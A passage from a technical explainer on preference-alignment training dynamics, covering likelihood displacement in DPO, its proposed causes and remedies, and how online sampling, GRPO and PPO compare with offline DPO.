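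The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if those responses are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### When a fall is correct

The objective can also require a preferred response to become less probable. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the shared optimum lowers the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.173, because some of B's probability moves to A, which is better. B is still better than C, so in a comparison of those two, the preferred response should become less probable.

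Something similar holds on average. If responses come from the reference policy, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is negative for every policy except the reference policy itself. In the three-response example it is −0.25, even though the new policy is the best one available. Now suppose that supervised fine-tuning has made the reference policy match the distribution of preferred responses exactly. Any later change to the policy, whether DPO or PPO makes it, must lower the average log-probability of new responses from that distribution.

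This gives some support to the idea, which Razin and colleagues credit to later work by Rafailov and co-workers, that the supervised stage causes displacement. But Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models that had skipped this stage, so it can't be the only cause. The average log-probability alone can't distinguish an improvement from a failure, because that depends on which responses gained probability.

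### How "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Each token in the vocabulary has an *output vector* of the same length. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of three words with invented two-dimensional output vectors, and it is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". If the output vectors are fixed, gradient descent can widen the gap between the two words' logits only by moving the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is $(1,0) - (1,-1) = (0,1)$. The table shows the effect of moving it three units.

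| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +3 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

"No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, which presumably carries their negative meaning, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction favours "Yes" over both. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.55, and "No" ends up about 320 times as probable as "Never". Displacement can therefore occur even when the model ranks the pair correctly, which distinguishes it from the ranking errors that Chen and colleagues studied.

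A general formula shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the trainable parameters. For training on a single pair in very small steps, the appendix by Razin and colleagues gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) = \beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\Big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\Big)$$

when one inserts the DPO weight. The first term in the large brackets is the effect of pushing the preferred response up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. The preferred response becomes less probable whenever the second is larger. That requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be the longer of the two.

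In the example, $g_w = (0.3, -0.1)$ and $g_l = (0.3, -1.1)$, so $\|g_w\|^2 = 0.10$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 0.20$, and the probability of "No" immediately starts to fall. The gradient for "No" is short because the model already gives it a probability of 0.80, while the gradient for "Never" is longer because the model gives it a low probability.

### From output vectors to a similarity score

To work out these gradients, Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state and every output vector as a parameter that can change freely. For responses of one token, their theorem implies that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

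$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Here $W_z$ is the output vector of token $z$. The first term measures how similar the preferred and rejected tokens are. The second is large when other likely tokens align with the difference between those two. A companion theorem shows that the other tokens with the highest alignment, $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$, gain most.

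Output vectors encode meaning roughly linearly, so the theorem can explain why a word with the opposite meaning might gain probability. For every pair of words in the main single-prompt experiments, the part of $W_w - W_l$ perpendicular to $W_w$ was longer than the part along $W_w$. In the example above, the whole difference is perpendicular to the vector for "No".

The full theorem also contains terms that increase the preferred token's probability. One is proportional to the squared length of the hidden state and arises because the output vectors train too. If they trained at the same rate as the hidden state in the example, this term would contribute 3.16 to the bracket, compared with −0.10 from the movement of the hidden state, and "No" would become more probable. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token could never become less probable if only the output vectors trained. The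 explanation therefore depends on most of the change coming from the hidden states. This is plausible in a large network, where most parameters affect the hidden state, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

With longer responses, each token has its own hidden state, and the theorem gains a sum of inner products between the hidden states of the two responses. Their coefficients lie between −2 and 2, and on average over 69% were positive in the models and datasets tested. Setting them all to 1 gives the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

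$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of each response. The score has the same form as the condition for displacement, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A high score should mean more displacement, and computing it takes one pass through the dataset without any training.

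To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the quartiles and the top, and ran DPO on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking of the groups by score perfectly matched their ranking by displacement for every model they tested. The log-probability of preferred responses fell in the groups with high scores and rose in those with low scores. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

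Response length may explain some of this success. Suppose every hidden state were the same unit vector. A pair with 10 preferred tokens and 20 rejected ones would score $200 - 100 = 100$, while swapping the lengths would give $200 - 400 = -200$. Real hidden states differ, but over 99% of their inner products on UltraFeedback were positive for Llama-3-8B, and pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. The comparison included two other similarity measures, neither of which predicted displacement, but it did not test length alone. Razin and colleagues use a length-corrected version of the score to filter data.

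### Training on a single prompt

The paper's best-known result comes from a very small experiment. Each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer is one token. After a brief supervised stage, each run trained a model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of answers. Each pair of answers had ten runs, each with a different prompt. The analysis excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

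| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Preferred token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 higher |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Among the top three gainers in one run of eight |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 higher |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 higher |
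| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Not among the top three gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 higher |

The third column lists the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, but the paper defines displacement as a fall from the start of training to the end. In four of the six cases, the probability rose, fell part of the way back and finished well above its starting value, so those runs show no displacement by that definition.

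The fall in the probability of "No" when it was preferred over "Never" was larger, from 0.85 to 0.01, but the harmful phase was short. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, as the theory would suggest. By step 25, however, a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and at step 100 the probability was still on such variants. The model was giving the right answer, although it had almost stopped producing the exact token "No".

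A response's probability could also change direction more than once. In a version of the experiment without the supervised stage, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". At step 5, the probability of "Sure" was 0.88 above its starting value. By step 25 "certain" had overtaken it, but by step 100 "Sure" was 0.99 above its starting value. The theorems describe the direction of change at one moment, so they can't predict the final probabilities in such a run.

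IPO also made preferred responses less probable. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. In the other five cases, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.01 and 0.25, but IPO used a learning rate ten times lower, so these smaller falls don't show that it is safer. IPO's finite target did little to limit the effect, because with a coefficient of 0.01 the loss favours widening the difference between the log-ratios until it reaches 50.

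### Refusals that turn into compliance

In a more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. For each prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model itself and labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a separate reward model chose between them. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

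DPO lowered both the loss and the refusal rate. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on the test prompts. The mechanism is probably the same as in the toy example. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the difference between them contains little that favours refusing. Training on only these pairs reduced the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset, as did training on only the pairs with two non-refusals.

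This is good evidence that displacement can defeat the purpose of training, because the data contained no instruction to be more helpful and no pair that preferred compliance to refusal. However, the setting is unusually favourable to displacement, because the dataset is narrow and the responses in most pairs barely differ on the quality that matters. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

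They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose. It rose more than when they trained on the full dataset with an added supervised term on the preferred responses, although that term also prevented the drop.

The filtered runs were also much shorter. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. The full dataset fills almost 12 batches. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Pairs from another source, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, caused no displacement, although those runs used a learning rate five times lower.

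### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues discuss an explanation from Pal and colleagues, who attribute displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other. For example, two solutions to a sum may differ in only one digit. Because the text after that digit is identical, lowering the probability of the rejected solution's later tokens can easily lower the probability of the preferred solution's as well. Pal and colleagues showed this effect in controlled settings, but edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. Edit distance does not capture the similarity between responses that share a meaning but few words, as two refusals often do.

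Another suggested cause is that the model is too small or has too many examples to fit at once. Neither is necessary, since displacement also occurred in the single-prompt runs, where an 8-billion-parameter model had only one pair to learn. More examples can still make displacement worse. The preferred answer to one prompt may be the rejected answer to another, so training on one pair counteracts training on the other. Razin and colleagues prove that even without such a conflict, training on one pair can make another pair's preferred answer less likely, if the first pair's preferred answer is already more likely than its rejected one.

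#### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a softmax redistributes probability when training makes a response less likely. They report that DPO gradually lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, more so after a longer supervised stage, whereas the probability of preferred responses rarely falls during supervised fine-tuning. None of the related responses they tracked became more likely during DPO either. They argue that most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, which they call the *squeezing effect*.

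When a gradient step lowers one token's log-probability, it lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The score of the most probable other token therefore rises most. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities below, and we take one large step solely to lower the rejected token's log-probability.

| Token | Before | After pushing the rejected token down |
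|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.90 | 0.957 |
| Preferred | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Another | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01 to lose, yet the preferred token lost more than half of its probability. If the rejected token had been the one at 0.90, the same step would have raised the preferred token from 0.06 to 0.069. The effect is therefore worst when the model is unlikely to produce the rejected response, which is common when another model generated the dataset. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this effect may also explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

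However, DPO also pushes the preferred token up in the same step. If both tokens follow the same text and training adjusts their scores directly, the effects on all other tokens' scores cancel. The preferred token's score rises by one unit and the rejected token's falls by one, which increases the preferred token's probability from 0.06 to about 0.15. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement cannot occur in this case, and they conclude that squeezing does not fully explain displacement.

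Their proof allows for more of it in long responses, because once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text and the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interaction is more complicated there and leave it to later work. The two accounts also agree that displacement is easier when the rejected response is unlikely, which in the general formula is because its gradient is large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing. It attributes them to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss has high curvature, and proposes an optimiser that discourages such curvature.

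#### Win rates

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that a gradient step makes a response more probable if it wins a larger share of its labelled comparisons than the current model implies, and less probable if it wins a smaller one. For example, a response that won two of its three comparisons would become more probable if the model implied a 50% win rate, but less probable if training had pushed that rate up to 80%.

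This rule can't account for most displacement. If a response appears in only one pair and wins, its win rate is 100%. The model-implied rate is always lower, so the rule predicts that the response's probability will rise at every step. Kim and colleagues observed such a rise when they took one step on a single pair, but when they took a step on a large batch, many preferred responses became less probable. They attribute part of the discrepancy to similarities in meaning between responses, which the rule leaves out.

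Their single-pair result is compatible with the falls that Razin and colleagues observed. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps before it began to fall, so a one-step test would have missed the fall.

### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies change the balance between the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one. The toy example shows how large a change each would need. At the start, the upward push adds 0.10 to the log-probability of "No", and the downward push on "Never" subtracts 0.20 from it. Both figures are before multiplying by the DPO weight, which is 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$.

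| Remedy | Change to the loss | Needed to stop the initial fall of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Adds $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ | $\lambda$ above 0.05 |
| DPO-Positive (DPOP) | Multiplies the upward push by $1+\lambda$ once the preferred response is below its initial probability | $\lambda$ above 1 |
| DPO-Shift | Multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below 1 | A factor below 0.5 |
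| Bounded-DPO (BDPO) | Averages the rejected response's probability with its reference probability | A weight below 0.5 on the current policy |

The supervised term keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset, including mediocre ones that were merely better than the alternative. DPOP, the method of Pal and colleagues, adds its extra push only after a preferred response's probability has fallen, but it does so whether the fall is harmful or correct. In the example with A, B and C, it would resist the necessary reduction in B's probability whenever B was preferred to C.

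DPO-Shift yields a smaller margin than DPO. With a factor of 0.4, the probability of "No" begins to rise slightly, but the gap between the two log-ratios grows only about a third as fast. The factor also changes the optimum, because the two implicit rewards no longer count equally. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, adjusts a similar factor during training. It can reduce the downward push on the rejected response to zero, at which point the model stops learning from that response.

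Cho and colleagues' BDPO starts out much like DPO-Shift, but its downward push on the rejected response weakens as that response becomes less probable. With equal weights, the push has half its normal strength at first and about 9% once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin. The drawback, as described earlier, is that the optimum for a single pair no longer depends on $\beta$.

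*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL divergence that keep DPO tractable but prevent the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses from going to zero.

Filtering by CHES doesn't change the loss function, but it can discard most of the data, and in the refusal experiment it discarded 95%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that pairs with similar responses may hold useful information even if they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss. For instance, a careful choice between two refusals could teach a model to decline more politely. For safety training, though, it seems sensible to start with pairs in which only one response refuses, and to check refusal rates as well as the loss.

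### Does reinforcement learning escape it?

The pairs in the refusal dataset were sampled from the model's own distribution, so sampling them that way is not enough to prevent likelihood displacement. But those pairs stayed fixed during training. A method that keeps sampling can draw "Yes" as it becomes more probable and give it a low reward.

In the toy example, let the rewards be 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Averaged over all the responses the policy might sample, the policy gradient now raises the log-probability of "No", initially by 0.17 per unit of training. The penalised "Yes" makes up 15% of the samples, while "Never" is too rare to have much influence.

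Real training uses small samples, which may not include "Yes". Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, draws several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's, so it needs no value function. With eight responses per group, about one group in ten in this example will contain "Never" but not "Yes". The update from such a group moves the hidden state along $(0,1)$, the same direction as DPO, and "No" becomes less probable.

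*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a similar problem in practice and named it *lazy likelihood displacement*: the log-probability of a correct answer falls after training, or rises by less than a small threshold. The paper reports that this happens frequently with GRPO and its variants and links it to the downward push on incorrect answers. Because the definition includes small rises, the frequency of lazy likelihood displacement overstates how often correct answers become less probable.

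*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call search tools while they answer. Its theorem shows that the effect is worse when the model assigns the incorrect response a low probability, or when the hidden states of the incorrect and correct responses are similar. Both conditions match the general formula for DPO, in which the preferred response can lose probability when the rejected response's gradient is large and similar to its own. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the squeezing effect, also includes GRPO among the methods that use such negative gradients.

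PPO's clipping and KL penalty give it some further protection against likelihood displacement. But PPO also lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages, and it does so through shared parameters, so displacement is still possible in principle.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) provides indirect evidence, because it measures the direction of gradients and not how often preferred responses lose probability under PPO. It separates the updates that raise probabilities from those that lower them, and compares each with the direction in which training eventually moved the model. Under PPO, the upward updates pointed in that direction and the downward updates mainly offset them. Under DPO, the downward updates eventually helped to shape the result for responses outside the training distribution.

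## Training on the model's own samples or on a fixed dataset

Suppose training accidentally makes a bad response more probable because it resembles responses that labellers preferred. The response appears in no comparison in the dataset, and its probability starts at 0.001. Under PPO, a batch of 64 responses to the same prompt has a 6% chance of including it. That chance rises to 47% when the response's probability reaches 0.01, and to 99.9% at 0.1. Once the policy samples the response, the reward model can give it a low score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty subtracts another 0.46 when the response's probability has risen a hundredfold. The update then makes the response less probable, and this correction gets stronger as the error grows.

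Offline DPO has no such feedback loop, because the bad response never enters its loss.

However, the same loop in PPO causes over-optimisation if the reward model overrates the bad response, because the policy samples that response more often and each update reinforces it.

### Sampling, labelling and the loss

PPO and DPO differ in whether they train on the model's own samples or on a fixed dataset, whether a separate reward model labels the responses, and which loss turns those labels into an update. People often mention only the first difference, calling PPO online and DPO offline, but one can change each of the three without changing the others.

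| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset | Usually people or a judge | DPO |
| Reward model distillation | A fixed dataset | A reward model | Squared loss on the margin |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Usually a reward model | DPO |
| PPO | The current policy | A reward model | Clipped policy gradient |

In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the preferred and rejected responses in a new pair. After one DPO update on such pairs, the policy generates new responses and the process repeats. If people label the pairs instead of a reward model, the only difference from offline DPO is the source of the responses.

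This restores much of the feedback loop without a separate KL penalty, because DPO pushes a losing response down harder the more its probability has risen. If the bad response that has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 loses to a response whose probability has not changed, its implicit reward is 0.46, so the margin is −0.46 and the pair gets a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.50.

Generating text at every step is slow, so some versions of DPO fall between online and offline training. *Semi-online* DPO generates responses with a copy of the policy that it refreshes every $s$ updates. Online DPO is the case $s = 1$, and offline DPO never refreshes the copy. *Iterative* DPO usually trains on a whole dataset before generating the next one.

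### Changing the sampling and keeping the loss

If fresh samples matter in themselves, DPO should improve as $s$ gets smaller. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO for comparison. In the maths runs, a program checked the final answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. In the chat runs, a reward model scored the responses. The offline runs used the same labelling and took all their responses from the initial model, so they differed from the online runs mainly in never getting newer samples.

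The table gives accuracy on Math500 (a set of competition problems) and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The maths and chat results come from separate runs.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
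| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO improved on the initial model by 11.3 points on Math500, compared with 6.3 for offline DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, online DPO gained 30.8 points and offline DPO gained 7.4. Both methods used the same labeller, and offline DPO trained on the initial model's own responses, so neither a missing reward model nor responses from other models can explain these gaps.

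The chat gap may be somewhat inflated. Those runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes through the prompts. Online DPO trained on new responses in every pass, while offline DPO reused the same pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on separate prompts, which would have limited the damage from repetition but could not have given offline DPO more data.

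The choice of loss mattered much less with fresh samples. Online DPO and GRPO differed on maths only within the noise, and each did better on one of the chat benchmarks. Neither pairing every correct response with every incorrect one nor adding the GRPO loss made a substantial difference to DPO. But GRPO has no value function, so the experiment does not show how PPO would have compared.

In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a supervised term on the preferred responses, a common remedy for likelihood displacement. It did not help, which they attribute to the preferred responses having lost little probability even without it.

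### What fresh samples add

When the reward model has learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO, its labels on fresh samples contain no new human judgements, so it is not obvious why those samples should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five possible explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model took the place of human labellers and relabelled four public datasets, two on helpfulness and harmlessness, one on summarisation and one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Offline training used these labels directly. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to these labels, then used that model to label pairs sampled from the current policy. Both methods used the IPO loss and started from the same 770-million-parameter policy. The golden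 model also judged quality, measured as the win rate against a strong fixed policy.

Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. This was true even though the offline runs covered several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

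The first explanation was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again with a range of settings. On most tasks, this did little better than ordinary offline training.

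The shuffled runs had the same responses, labels and loss as the online run, so only the order can account for the difference. In the original order, each pair contains responses that the policy was likely to give at that point in training. After shuffling, the policy may have to learn from responses it no longer produces or does not yet produce. A little shuffling did not reduce performance, which is consistent with the success of semi-online DPO. On the Chatbot Arena data, even full shuffling came close to online performance.

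Another possible explanation was that the original responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate. The golden model then labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the initial policy only slightly. Pairing a response from an early online policy with one from the final policy, for greater contrast, did not help either. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the initial policy.

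The squeezing effect would predict something similar, since lowering the probability of a response that the model hardly ever produces has the worst side effects. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses helped a lot with a model ten times as large, so quality still matters. But a dataset that works well for one model may work poorly for another whose initial outputs are very different from the responses in the dataset.

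The preference models were better than the policies at predicting which response would win, but accuracy did not explain the policies' win rates. Measured by log-ratios, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and wrote better responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* likewise found almost no relationship between DPO's accuracy on preference pairs and its win rate. A developer therefore can't choose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on preference pairs.

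Tang and colleagues also tried supervised training on the winner of each pair, which never directly lowers the probability of the losing response. The gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks, but this time training on the shuffled data did about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that directly lower the probability of some responses.

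Scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. With shuffled data, the gap narrowed faster on two of the three tasks tested.

IPO complicates this comparison because it trains the model to beat the responses in its training data, so changing the source of those responses also changes the optimum. Online IPO trains the model to beat its own improving responses, which is closer to the final test against a strong policy. Part of its advantage may come from this more suitable target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's optimum does not depend on the source of the responses, so the results of Lanchantin and colleagues are cleaner evidence on DPO.

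### When the best responses are rare

The benefit also depends on how far training must move the policy from the reference policy. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built tasks that let them control this distance. In one, the reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the reference policy rarely produced. In another, it favoured responses of about 203 tokens, the average length in the data.

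The experiments used PPO and varied how many responses it collected before updating on them. With larger collections, later updates used more outdated samples. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results on the short-response task but made almost no difference on the average-length task. A third task also rewarded short responses, but 95% of its preference data came from an artificially shortened distribution that differed from the reference policy's. Fresher samples helped even more on this task than on the original short-response task.

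Reusing samples hurt PPO less than training on stale ones did. PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's limits on updates from samples that no longer match the policy. Reuse can hurt a method that simply trains on its best samples, because the repeated updates keep pulling the policy back towards old responses.

They also looked separately at the *negative gradient*, the part of an update that lowers a response's probability. Offline DPO has one, and supervised training on preferred responses does not. DPO did better on both short-response tasks and on two public preference datasets. The two methods performed similarly on the average-length task.

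Online DPO combines fresh samples with a negative gradient. On both short-response tasks, it learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and reached a better result. When the reward favoured the average length, all the methods performed similarly. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO will not always beat PPO. Their results make it hard to attribute PPO's advantage over offline DPO to PPO's loss, because DPO's loss did better than PPO's on the short-response tasks when both used fresh samples.

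### How close online DPO comes to the RLHF gradient

Fresh samples do not turn DPO into PPO. Let two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from the current policy, and let $\Delta$ be their true reward difference and $m$ the difference between their implicit rewards. The gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with the true reward, is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(\Delta - m)\,\nabla\big(\log\pi(y_1) - \log\pi(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

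If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the update from online DPO is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla\big(\log\pi(y_1) - \log\pi(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Both gradients are zero when $m = \Delta$ for every pair, which is the shared optimum. The two methods can take different routes to it because the sigmoid in online DPO's gradient flattens out at large reward differences. Suppose the implicit reward difference is too small by 0.1 in each of two pairs, and is near 0 in the first pair and near 4 in the second. The RLHF gradient weights these errors equally, while online DPO weights the first about 14 times as heavily as the second.

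One can compensate by sampling the second kind of pair 14 times as often. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a sampler that does this. For small errors, $\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(m)$ is about $\sigma'(m)(\Delta - m)$, so the sampler has to cancel the factor $\sigma'(m)$. It can do so because

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(m)} = 2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}$$

The constant corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy $\pi$. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from each of two altered policies:

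$$\pi^+(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)}, \qquad \pi^-(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\hat r(y)}$$

The first altered policy goes further in the direction training has taken so far, and the second moves part of the way back towards the reference policy. The sampler chooses at random between an ordinary pair of responses and a pair with one response from each altered policy. With suitable weights on the prompts, the DPO update then points in the same direction as the RLHF gradient, apart from a second-order error.

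That error can be large when rewards differ a lot. If the implicit difference $m$ is 0 and the true difference is 1, the corrected signal is 0.92, close to the true value. For a true difference of 3 it is only 1.81, and for 6 it is 1.99. No sampler can recover the full size of a large difference from a single comparison, because the labels are nearly unanimous whether the difference is 3 or 6. The correction can also overshoot. If $m = 3$ and the true difference is 1, the signal is −4.9 instead of −2.

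Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of the sampler on Llama-3.1-8B. It reached a higher reward at a lower KL divergence than the other samplers they tried, and reduced labelling and computation by over 40% in iterative DPO. The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the final reward, so the results show efficient optimisation but don't show whether people would prefer the responses.

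The theory also assumes that labels are random, so the worse response is sometimes preferred. Lanchantin and colleagues instead always preferred the response with the higher score, so the labels didn't record the size of the difference. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it does with unanimous labels in a fixed dataset. This effect weakens only when the policy stops producing the losing response and the pair no longer comes up. Using fresh samples therefore doesn't make $\beta$ mean what it does in PPO.

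### When sampling changes the optimum

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sampler affects how quickly DPO learns but not its optimal policy, as long as the comparisons still link all the responses. If preferences don't follow that model, the optimum can also depend on the sampler. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect mainly for IPO, whose optimum has a simple formula for any set of preferences.

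In an example with three responses, D, E and F, D beats each of the others 55% of the time, and E beats F 95% of the time. D is the best response in the sense that it beats each of the others more than half the time. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO gives the following probabilities.

| Share of D, E and F in the data | Probability of D | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.26 | 0.71 |
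| 45%, 50% and 5% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

E ranks first in the first row because it beats the weak response F so often. When F is rare in the data, those wins count for less and D ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution puts the head-to-head winner first for every set of preferences, although for any given set that has such a winner, some distribution does. Finding that distribution requires knowing the preferences, but a reasonable choice is to sample good responses more often, as a partly trained model would.

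Training on the model's own samples has the drawback of reducing variety. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 1, 0 and −4 for three responses. If the data contain the three equally often, IPO makes the first 4.8 times as probable as the second. If the third makes up only 10% of the data, the ratio is 8.1. The first two responses almost always beat the third, so only comparisons between the first two separate them. A policy that samples its own best responses more often will therefore learn to favour the best one more strongly.

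#### Repeated rounds

In iterative training, the policy from one round generates the data for the next. It often becomes the new reference policy as well, and this has a larger effect than it might seem. If each round reaches the optimum for the same reward $r$, the policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(n\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/n$. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the best response had a probability of 0.784 after one round. After five rounds, its probability would be 0.996 if the reference were updated each round. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 0.784 after any number of rounds of fresh data.

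In their maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses, with lower reward, if they kept the reference policy fixed. The model's next-token choices also became much less varied in all the maths runs that used fresh samples, including those with GRPO.

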